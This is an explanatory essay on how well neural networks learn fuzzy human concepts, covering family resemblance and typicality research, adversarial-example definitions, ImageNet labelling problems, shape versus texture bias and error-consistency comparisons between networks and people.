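# How well machine-learning systems learn fuzzy human concepts, and what adversarial examples imply for AI alignment

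## What fuzzy concepts and adversarial examples are

A fuzzy concept has better and worse examples, and borderline cases that no agreed definition settles. "Cat", "smile" and "harm" are all fuzzy concepts. Most people apply them easily, but few could write down a rule that covers every cat and nothing else, and two people who know all the facts may still disagree over whether an expression was a smile. Neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI, learn to apply such concepts from examples that people have labelled, and they often do it very well on ordinary inputs. But people can often fool them with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed on purpose so that a model gets them wrong, though a person would still give the original answer. For instance, a photograph of a cat can often be altered so slightly that it still looks like a cat to a person, but the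 network gives it another label.

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, care about this because people state instructions, rewards and values in fuzzy concepts. Nobody can define "helpful" or "harm" exactly, so a system has to learn what they mean largely from examples, much as a network learns "cat". Researchers disagree about whether success with cats and smiling faces is any reason to expect success with values.

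### Concepts without definitions

According to what philosophers call the classical theory, a concept is a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the stock example of "bachelor", which applies to all unmarried men and nothing else. The theory is attractive because it reduces categorizing something to checking whether it meets a list of conditions. But convincing definitions have proved very hard to find. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier challenged the definition in 1963, and dozens of papers since have not produced a replacement that philosophers agree on.

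Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) suggested that, for many words, the things they cover share no single defining feature. Wittgenstein asked readers to look at what games have in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball against a wall has neither. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but takes hardly any skill. Games are connected by overlapping similarities, like the build, features and eye colour that recur among relatives, and Wittgenstein called these similarities "family resemblances". People can draw a sharp boundary around "game" for a special purpose, but the word was usable before anyone drew one. They teach it by giving examples, which they expect the learner to take in a particular way. Wittgenstein thought ethical words like "good" were even harder to define, and compared the attempt to drawing a sharp outline around colours that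 run into each other.

Two decades later the psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested this idea in *Family Resemblances*. They took six everyday categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 members of each, and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Each attribute scored one point for every member of the category that had it, and an item's family-resemblance score was the total for its attributes. Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 depending on the category (1 would be perfect agreement). So the items that people regard as the best examples of a category are the ones that share most with its other members.

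The same data gave little support to the idea that categories have definitions. In four of the six categories, only one attribute was true of all 20 members, and in the other two, none was. The shared attribute was often useless as a definition, such as "you eat it" for fruit. Rosch and Mervis suggested that people still feel sure a common core exists because they think of typical members, which do have a great deal in common. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical, which included skates and an elevator, shared two.

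"Cat" is a narrower category than "vehicle". Narrower categories have more attributes that all their members share, but some members are still more typical than others. When Rosch and Mervis repeated the exercise with pictures of cars, chairs, lamps and similar objects, typicality again followed family resemblance, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Their instructions described a retriever as a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese as less so.

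Typicality ratings alone do not prove that a concept is fuzzy. James Hampton points out in *Concepts as Prototypes* (2006) that people rate some odd numbers as better examples of "odd number" than others, even though "odd number" has a sharp definition. How people classify borderline cases is better evidence. In *Natural categories* (1978), McCloskey and Glucksberg had 30 students decide in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. For items like bookends, they disagreed with one another and often contradicted their own earlier answers, as much as 25% of the time by Hampton's account. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (2019), Verheyen, White and Égré found the same instability when they asked 60 students questions such as whether chess is a sport. They traced part of it to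 students using different criteria for membership on the two occasions.

Letting people answer "don't know" does not make their answers more consistent. In an experiment by Hampton and a student, Bayo Aina, people who answered yes or no repeated 83% of their answers a week later. A second group, who could also choose a middle option, repeated only 73%. More than 5% of that group's answers changed from "definitely yes" to "definitely no" or the reverse. So the borderline region has no clear boundary, and for items inside it there is no single human answer against which to judge a machine's.

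The linguist William Labov mapped such a region in the 1970s by showing people drawings of containers and asking what they were. According to the summary in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021), people named the typical cups and bowls consistently, and disagreed widely about vessels too tall for a bowl but too wide for a cup. Labov expressed the result as a formula, which a course handout, Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle*, reproduces. Let r be the amount by which a container's ratio of width to depth departs from 1. Up to some value r_b, people simply say "cup". Between r_b and a larger value r_t, they say "cup" with probability

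(r_t − r) / (r_t − r_b),

which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. If r_b were 0.5 and r_t were 1.5, a container with r = 1 would be a cup half the time. The threshold r_b is not fixed either. A handle, a saucer or a hot drink inside each raises it, so that wider vessels still count as cups.

Context also moves the boundary. In *Violation of Leggett–Garg Inequality in Perceiving Cup-like Objects and Cognitive Contextuality*, Zhan, Khrennikov and Zhu (2024) showed Mandarin speakers 176 images of a vessel with a base that ranged in tiny steps from a quarter of its height to twice its height. Whether people called an image a cup depended heavily on whether the images appeared in widening, narrowing or shuffled order. In a second experiment, it also depended on whether they imagined the vessel holding coffee, rice or cut flowers.

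Concepts are more than bundles of visible features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people, including children, say a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists now mostly accept that people use typical features, remembered examples and informal theories of what makes a thing the kind it is, and that they use different ones on different occasions. A network that has only processed photographs has much less information to use.

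### How a classifier learns a label

A classifier is a model that takes an input and gives a probability to each of a fixed set of labels. For an image classifier, the input is a list of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes how a neural network computes the probabilities. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

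Training begins with weights that give useless answers. The network processes a photograph that a person has labelled "cat", and a formula called the loss measures how bad the output was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The training program then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a procedure called gradient descent. After many repetitions over a large collection of labelled photographs, the network gives high probabilities to the right labels, usually for new photographs too.

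Nobody defines "cat" during this process. People supply the labels, and engineers choose the layout of the network and the loss. Even the loss carries little information about the concept. As Freiesleben observes, one could reasonably hold that mistaking a leopard for a cheetah is a smaller error than mistaking it for an elephant, but a loss that counts every misclassification equally makes no such distinction. Training pushes the network towards the probability of each label given the input, which in principle suits fuzzy concepts rather well. If labellers called a certain vessel a cup 60% of the time, the output with the lowest average loss would be 0.6, the kind of graded answer Labov recorded.

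Training a network only partly resembles the way people teach one another. Wittgenstein's teacher expects the pupil to take the examples in a particular way, and a human pupil usually does. In training, only the labels indicate how to take the examples, and many rules fit the same labels. For example, a network can learn to separate huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, a case Freiesleben cites. If most of the wolves in the training photographs stand in snow, a rule based on snow gets a low loss, and nothing in gradient descent favors a rule about the animals instead.

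### Average case and worst case

The snow rule works as long as new photographs resemble the old ones. The training distribution is the range of inputs a model's training examples were drawn from, along with how often each occurs. Researchers normally measure accuracy on fresh examples from the same distribution. A high score is good evidence of how the model will do on more inputs like these, but much weaker evidence of how it will do on others. Freiesleben notes that the best possible predictor is only determined for inputs that have some probability of occurring. For other inputs the network has to extrapolate, and two networks with identical training losses may extrapolate quite differently.

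An accuracy score is also an average, which researchers estimate by counting errors on a few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs. Worst-case performance is how the model does on the most damaging input someone could choose. Measuring it needs another method, because rare failures hardly ever turn up in a sample. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, so the system would look just like one that never fails. Someone who searches for the failure may find it quickly. Such a low error rate may therefore be tolerable if the system meets only random inputs, but it gives very little reassurance once something is selecting the inputs.

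The difference is easy to state in symbols. Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. Average-case performance is the mean of L(f(x), y) over inputs drawn from the distribution. The usual worst-case measure is the mean of

max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ within distance ε of x.

This measure still averages over starting points, but for each one it uses the most harmful nearby variant, which takes a search to find.

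### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The formal definition of an adversarial example follows the same pattern. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for comparing how well classifiers withstand attack, define it for a classifier f that gives each label c a score f(x)_c. A change δ to the input x succeeds if

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

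In words, the label with the highest score is no longer the correct one, and the size of the change is at most ε, the attacker's perturbation budget. For images, researchers most often measure the size of a change by the pixel value that changes most. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the usual budget is 4/255, which means no pixel value may change by more than 4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. An attack is "targeted" if the attacker aims for a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. Evaluations commonly assume that the attacker knows everything about the model.

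The formula relies on human judgment implicitly, through the choice of ε, which researchers set low enough that the true label should stay the same. That assumption is safe for a clear photograph of a cat but less safe for a vessel halfway between a cup and a bowl, which the same person may label differently when asked again. The definition therefore works best for examples well away from a concept's boundary. Larger changes can also preserve the true label. Carlini and colleagues point out that a malicious program can be completely rewritten and remain malicious. Its author wants it to evade a detector and still do its damage.

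Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size. Researchers therefore run attacks, which search for a successful δ, and report the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly after the strongest known attacks within the budget. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack may be too weak to find a δ that exists. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 30 of those 90. Its measured robust accuracy is 60%, which a better attack could lower but not raise. Other methods prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues note that these often understate robustness by a wide margin.

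A model that scores well against small changes to its inputs may still fail against a less restricted attacker. But Carlini and colleagues consider it almost certain that a model which fails against these small changes will also fail under more realistic conditions.

### Three questions about a learned concept

The question "Has the network learned what a cat is?" combines several questions that need different evidence. One is whether the network gives the same answers as people. Accuracy tests address this, though borderline cases limit what they can show.

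Another is whether it gives those answers for similar reasons. The husky classifier could correctly label every photo of a wolf in snow without having learned anything about wolves. To detect this, researchers compare the mistakes that networks and people make, or which things each treats as similar. Freiesleben concludes from the existing evidence that networks probably learn some concepts that people have and some that people don't.

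A separate question is whether a model's answers stay correct when something searches for inputs that break them. The searcher may be a person trying to get past a spam filter, or an automatic process that adjusts inputs to obtain a high score, with no intention to deceive anyone. Carlini and colleagues describe settings in which models are more accurate than people on ordinary inputs but fall to the level of random guessing under attack. Conversely, a network could in principle classify by features that no person uses and still be very hard to fool.

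## Accuracy on ordinary and difficult images

The simplest way to test whether a network applies concepts as people do is to count how often its labels for new photographs match people's. For most of the 2010s, researchers did this with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include desks, teapots and more than a hundred breeds of dog.

### The human baseline

An annual competition ranked models by "top-5 error", the share of images for which the official label was not among a model's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network won by a wide margin, and to 6.7% in 2014.

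The human error rate usually compared with these figures, 5.1%, comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, choosing from an on-screen list of all 1,000 categories with 13 example photographs of each. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of 258 images wrong, and about half of those errors came from not considering the right category at all. More than a third of the first annotator's errors came from confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog. The 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, seldom made that kind of error, but about a fifth of its errors involved very small or thin objects, which caused none of the first annotator's errors.

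He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first below the human rate. They cautioned that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

A model allowed five guesses per image can avoid making some distinctions. For example, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can list them all. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, allowed one answer per image and counted it as correct if expert reviewers accepted it as a label for that image. Five of the researchers trained for the task, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, and labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure. On the ImageNet half,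 the best person scored 97.3% and the best model 95.5%. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99% and the best model 95%.

People's scores changed by at most a point on the newer photographs, while every model's score fell by 5 to 8 points. The models' versions of the concepts seem to have depended more than people's on the particular photographs that ImageNet's makers had gathered. Greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop, since the new images were no harder for people.

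Models overtook the best person soon afterwards. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) used updated labels to rescore the same person and two newer models on the ImageNet half. The better model scored 98.6% and the person 97.4%, though the person was still slightly ahead on objects, at 99.0% to 98.8%.

### Faulty labels and fuzzy ones

A panel of five reviewed each of 676 apparent mistakes by a large image classifier. The paper's title refers to one of them, a photograph of a bagel before baking. The official label was "dough" and the model's answer was "bagel". The panel decided that 298 of the 676 were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the official label. About 40% of the rest were errors that would be obvious to a person who knew the categories, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for some oddly shaped pieces of dough. The others were subtler, and the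 panel thought that even trained people might argue over some of them.

Many of the faults come from how ImageNet's makers collected the labels. They searched the web for a category name and asked people whether each picture showed that category. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) that a label can look plausible until someone sees the alternatives. One picture labelled "quill" shows a feather boa. Their raters considered up to eight candidate labels side by side, producing 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. When a recent model's prediction differed from the original label and only one of the two was among the new labels, it was usually the model's. Tsipras and colleagues found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that annotators selected some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of images.

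In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, the most thorough relabelling so far, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images showed things from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

Most of these labelling problems have little to do with fuzzy concepts. Labelling a suspension bridge "pier" is simply an error, and a photograph of a desk with a keyboard on it has two right answers. But the annotators also met questions that looking more closely at the image could not settle, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The first instruction they were given, to mark every visible object, failed because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. Even careful relabelling leaves some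 disagreement. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that Volkov and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues disagreed about whether the original label was right for 14% of images.

A high score on ImageNet's original labels can partly reflect what a model has learned about the labelling process. Photographs of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels for these photographs would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which correct label was usually the official one. Results with the corrected labels of Volkov and colleagues fit this account. The corrections raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, by 5.1 points, but raised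 that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, by only 0.05 points.

### Scoring against a spread of answers

Even a corrected label doesn't show how much people agree about an image. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which records about 50 people's answers for each test image in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The most common answer differs from the official label for only 0.8% of the images, according to Guo, but CIFAR-10H also includes the less common answers.

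An invented example shows how this changes the scoring. Suppose that 30 of 50 people call a blurred picture a cat, 15 call it a dog and 5 call it a deer. The vote shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a model gives the three labels probabilities q_cat, q_dog and q_deer, its loss against the votes is

−(0.6 ln q_cat + 0.3 ln q_dog + 0.1 ln q_deer).

This is the ordinary training loss, averaged over the 50 voters instead of calculated for one official label. Three models might do as follows, where a lower loss is better:

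| Model | Cat | Dog | Deer | Loss against the label "cat" | Loss against the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Model A is easily the best when measured against the single label but the worst when measured against the votes, because it gives almost no probability to answers that 20 of the 50 people chose. An accuracy test would mark model C wrong, since its top answer is "dog", yet its probabilities are much closer to the human answers than A's. No model could get a loss below 0.90 against the votes on this picture, because that much comes from disagreement among the voters.

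Peterson and colleagues also trained networks on the votes. However, vote shares do not show whether people confidently disagreed about a picture or were all guessing.

### Photographs that models find hard

Researchers have also built test sets of unmodified but difficult images. For ObjectNet, released in 2019, people photographed everyday objects in varied contexts. ImageNet-A, from 2021, contains 7,500 photographs from the web that ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified and that human annotators judged to clearly show a single object.

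Newer models get many of these images right. Volkov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a model trained on images paired with text, on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet to look for label errors. The two models gave the same answer on 3,541 of the ImageNet-A images, and about 85% of those answers matched the official label. Each model is therefore right on at least 40% of ImageNet-A, and possibly more, since it may also be right on images where the two disagree. The same calculation gives at least 58% for ObjectNet.

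Choosing images that models get wrong also selects mislabelled images, because a correct answer is then counted as an error. Guo tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet. All 66 missed the same 1,892 of the 50,000 validation images, and 61% of those that could be checked had wrong labels. Only 11% were the kind of image a difficult test should contain, a correctly labelled picture of a single object. ImageNet-A seems to have largely avoided this problem. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images they could judge, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself.

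Some images are still hard to classify after their labels have been checked. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified and kept the 444 for which both relabellings agreed that the official category was the only one present. A separate group of 36 models, most trained on much more data, averaged 44% accuracy on these images.

### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026 the leading general-purpose models could answer free-form questions about pictures, so they could be tested more broadly than by choosing among 1,000 labels. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with an image. In one, the model must say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

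The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details but need the same skill. The researchers kept an original only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and at least three out of four people got it right. People typically needed about a minute.

Each of 18 models then answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. A model that is right five times out of six on one question and always right on the other three scores only one third for the family.

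The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the consistency measure. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. The gaps between models were wider on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency, though refusals to answer accounted for about four of those points. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% on single tries and 18.6% on consistency.

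Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. More reasoning helped much less on vision questions than on symbolic ones. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions and by 3 on vision.

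A question's difficulty for people is also a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. Across the larger pool of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and best on vision (84%). In the final set, models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%).

These results do not establish that people are more reliable. Four people answered each original question once, without tools, and were right 91% of the time on the questions that stayed in the test, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody measured whether a person could get 16 out of 16. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so the error rates do not carry over to everyday use. Most of the questions also have sharp answers, and a model that gets one wrong by miscounting mugs may still have a good concept of a mug.

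### Right answers and rare failures

An accuracy score does not show why an answer was right, as the example of the wolves in snow also illustrates. Vasudevan and colleagues found that their classifier had labelled a photograph "dishwasher" although it showed no dishwasher. Eight of the ten training photographs that the network represented most similarly showed cluttered dishes and no machine. The reviewers noticed this cue only because it had produced a wrong answer.

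A score also doesn't show where the failures are. Some are too rare to turn up in a sample, while others are frequent but confined to a few inputs. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant in one family of spatial questions, where 78 of the 108 answers were wrong. The other three questions in the family produced 11 wrong answers in total, so anyone who had tested only those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

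## Experiments comparing the errors of networks and people

A network could identify the cat in an ordinary photograph by its outline, its fur or, often, the sofa underneath. To find out which of these cues a network uses, researchers alter images so that the cues conflict or one is missing. They also check whether networks and people get the same images wrong.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known images with conflicting cues for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were the standard design for image classifiers at the time.) The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Each of the 1,280 images combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, from a list of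 16 that included cats, elephants, clocks and bottles. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on a category. The experimenters told them that there was no right answer and to go by their own impression.

Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and surface texture point to different labels. If an observer gives the shape's category for n_s images and the texture's category for n_t, the shape bias is

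n_s / (n_s + n_t).

The formula ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. The researchers used only pictures of objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly, so the networks could recognise each separately.

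The preference for texture depended heavily on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than the ordinary version under most kinds of noise and distortion, although it had not been trained on any of them. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60%, compared with 76% for the ordinary version, but a network trained on both kinds of image, and then again on ordinary ones, reached 77%.

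### Shortcuts

Relying on texture can be seen as a case of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the training distribution but depends on something other than what people mean by the label.

Backgrounds are a common source of shortcuts, as with the wolves in snow. Beery and colleagues (2018) described a network that recognises a cow on grass but not on a beach, a failure that Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) mention in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*.

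Much of ImageNet can also be solved from small patches of each image, without any information about an object's overall form. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches nine pixels wide, without using how distant parts of the image fit together. The right category was among its five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, against 93% for the full network. When they trained and tested on the stylised images instead, the figures were 10% and 79%.

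### Texture or local shape

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion drawn from the cue-conflict images. They point out that the transferred textures also carried colour and fragments of outline. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so the images contained more evidence for texture than for shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The background texture seems to matter a good deal. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing it raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on stylised images did.

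Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much of their accuracy 20 people and 12 networks kept. They disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the squares. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shapes, meaning the outlines of parts. A smoothing filter reduced texture, and converting the image to grey removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

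| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling the squares leaves most of the texture in place, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28%, which suggests that it relied on local shapes. However, it also lost 20% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost only 2%. It depended more than people did on both local shapes and texture, so "texture bias" seems too narrow a name for the difference. The experiment has weaknesses too, since most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and shuffling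 creates artificial edges that may reduce a network's accuracy for unrelated reasons.

CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, came closest to people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that networks rely markedly less on texture and more on shape when language guides their training, though it measured this with cue-conflict images.

Another problem with shape bias as a measure is that it is a ratio. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that a model which identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one which identifies 80% and 20%. A rise in the score may only mean that the model has become worse at recognising textures. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained. Their replacement test uses 6,000 clearer images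 that isolate shape or texture, and considers all the labels a model can give. ResNet-50's texture score was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The two tests measure somewhat different things, because how well a model recognises each cue in isolation does not determine which one it follows when they conflict.

### Counting shared errors

To build any of these images, researchers have to decide in advance which cues to separate. Error consistency, which doesn't require that choice, measures how much more often two observers, whether people or networks, err on the same items than would be expected from their accuracies alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, calculate it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters.

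Suppose the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂. If their errors were unrelated, the share of images on which both would be right or both wrong is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Write c_obs for the share on which this actually happens. Then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For example, if a person and a network each label 90 of 100 images correctly, by chance they would both be right on 81 images and both wrong on 1, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. They then share 3 of their 10 errors, compared with 1 expected by chance. Kappa would be 1 if they shared all 10 errors and 0 if their errors were unrelated.

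Most of the 86% agreement comes from both observers being good at the task. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain how to interpret kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Suppose two equally accurate observers reach the observed agreement because one copies some answers from the other and gives the rest independently. Kappa is the share of answers copied, which here would be 22%.

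Kappa depends only on whether each answer was right, so a person who calls a blurred cat a dog and a network that calls it a truck count as agreeing. Two observers can also err on the same images for different reasons, so a high kappa does not prove that they use the same method. A kappa near zero is better evidence that they use different methods.

On the cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.33 between pairs of people and only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.08 with people, so ResNet-50's greater accuracy did not come with more humanlike errors. Networks agreed far more with one another, and two with quite different designs reached 0.79 in one experiment.

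### Larger training sets and image generators

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, blurred pictures and pictures with added noise. The best networks now matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most sets. Larger training sets helped more than new designs did.

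Networks came closer to people in accuracy than in the errors they made. On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), more accurate networks also made more human-like errors, but on the other 12 they did not. Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million images, was right 83% of the time across the 17 sets but had a kappa of only 0.17 with people. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million, was right less often (71%) but had a higher kappa (0.28).

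Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, two networks with the same architecture trained on different images should agree less than two networks with different architectures trained on the same images. They found this pattern when they compared networks trained on ordinary and stylised photographs. The result supports their explanation but does not identify the shortcuts.

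Jaini and colleagues built classifiers from models that generate images from text, such as Imagen and Stable Diffusion. To classify a picture, they add random noise to the picture and have the model remove it once for each category, guided each time by a prompt naming that category, such as "a bad photo of a dog". They repeat this with different amounts of noise and choose the category whose reconstructions are closest to the original picture. This is too slow for practical use, but it lets researchers test what the generator has learned about each concept.

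Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, as high as any person's in the original experiment. Its kappa with people, averaged over the 17 sets, was the highest anyone had reported, but still well below the kappa between people.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on 17 sets | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
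| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

The last row comes from an attempt to explain the generators' shape bias. These models learn by removing noise, which hides fine texture more than large shapes. When Jaini and colleagues added similar noise to ResNet-50's images, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy fell and its errors became slightly less like people's. So a network can acquire a nearly human preference for shape without otherwise coming closer to human judgment.

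### Problems with kappa

Kappa depends more on accuracy than one would expect from its formula. Klein and colleagues show that if one observer makes no errors, kappa is zero however accurate the other is. Two observers with different accuracies also cannot agree completely. On silhouettes, for example, people in the 2020 experiment averaged 75% and networks 54%. Observers with those scores must disagree on at least 21% of the images, which limits kappa to about 0.56. Some of the apparent difference between people and networks may therefore reflect only a difference in accuracy.

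*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reaches the same conclusion but questions the very high agreement between networks. In a comparison with data from monkeys, kappa averaged 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between monkeys. The paper attributes the much higher figures in earlier work to biases in the step that turns a network's internal activity into an answer.

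Kappa is also noisy because it depends on a small number of errors. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, which is roughly as large as the difference between people and networks in the 2021 study. They recommend at least 1,000 images, at a difficulty where observers are right about 75% of the time.

They then recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals. People still agreed more with one another than with the networks. But the intervals for networks with neighbouring ranks overlapped, so it was impossible to tell from the data which was more human-like. The same problem affected Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain. Any of the top ten networks could have been in second place on its error-consistency scores.

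### General-purpose models

More recent models still make different errors from people on many images. Kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 on *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images designed to challenge models trained on very large collections from the web.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial general-purpose models, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those 34 matched people's errors as closely as people matched one another's, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement, measured by kappa. The median agreement for the other 30 was 78% of the level between people, although several of them were as accurate as the leading four.

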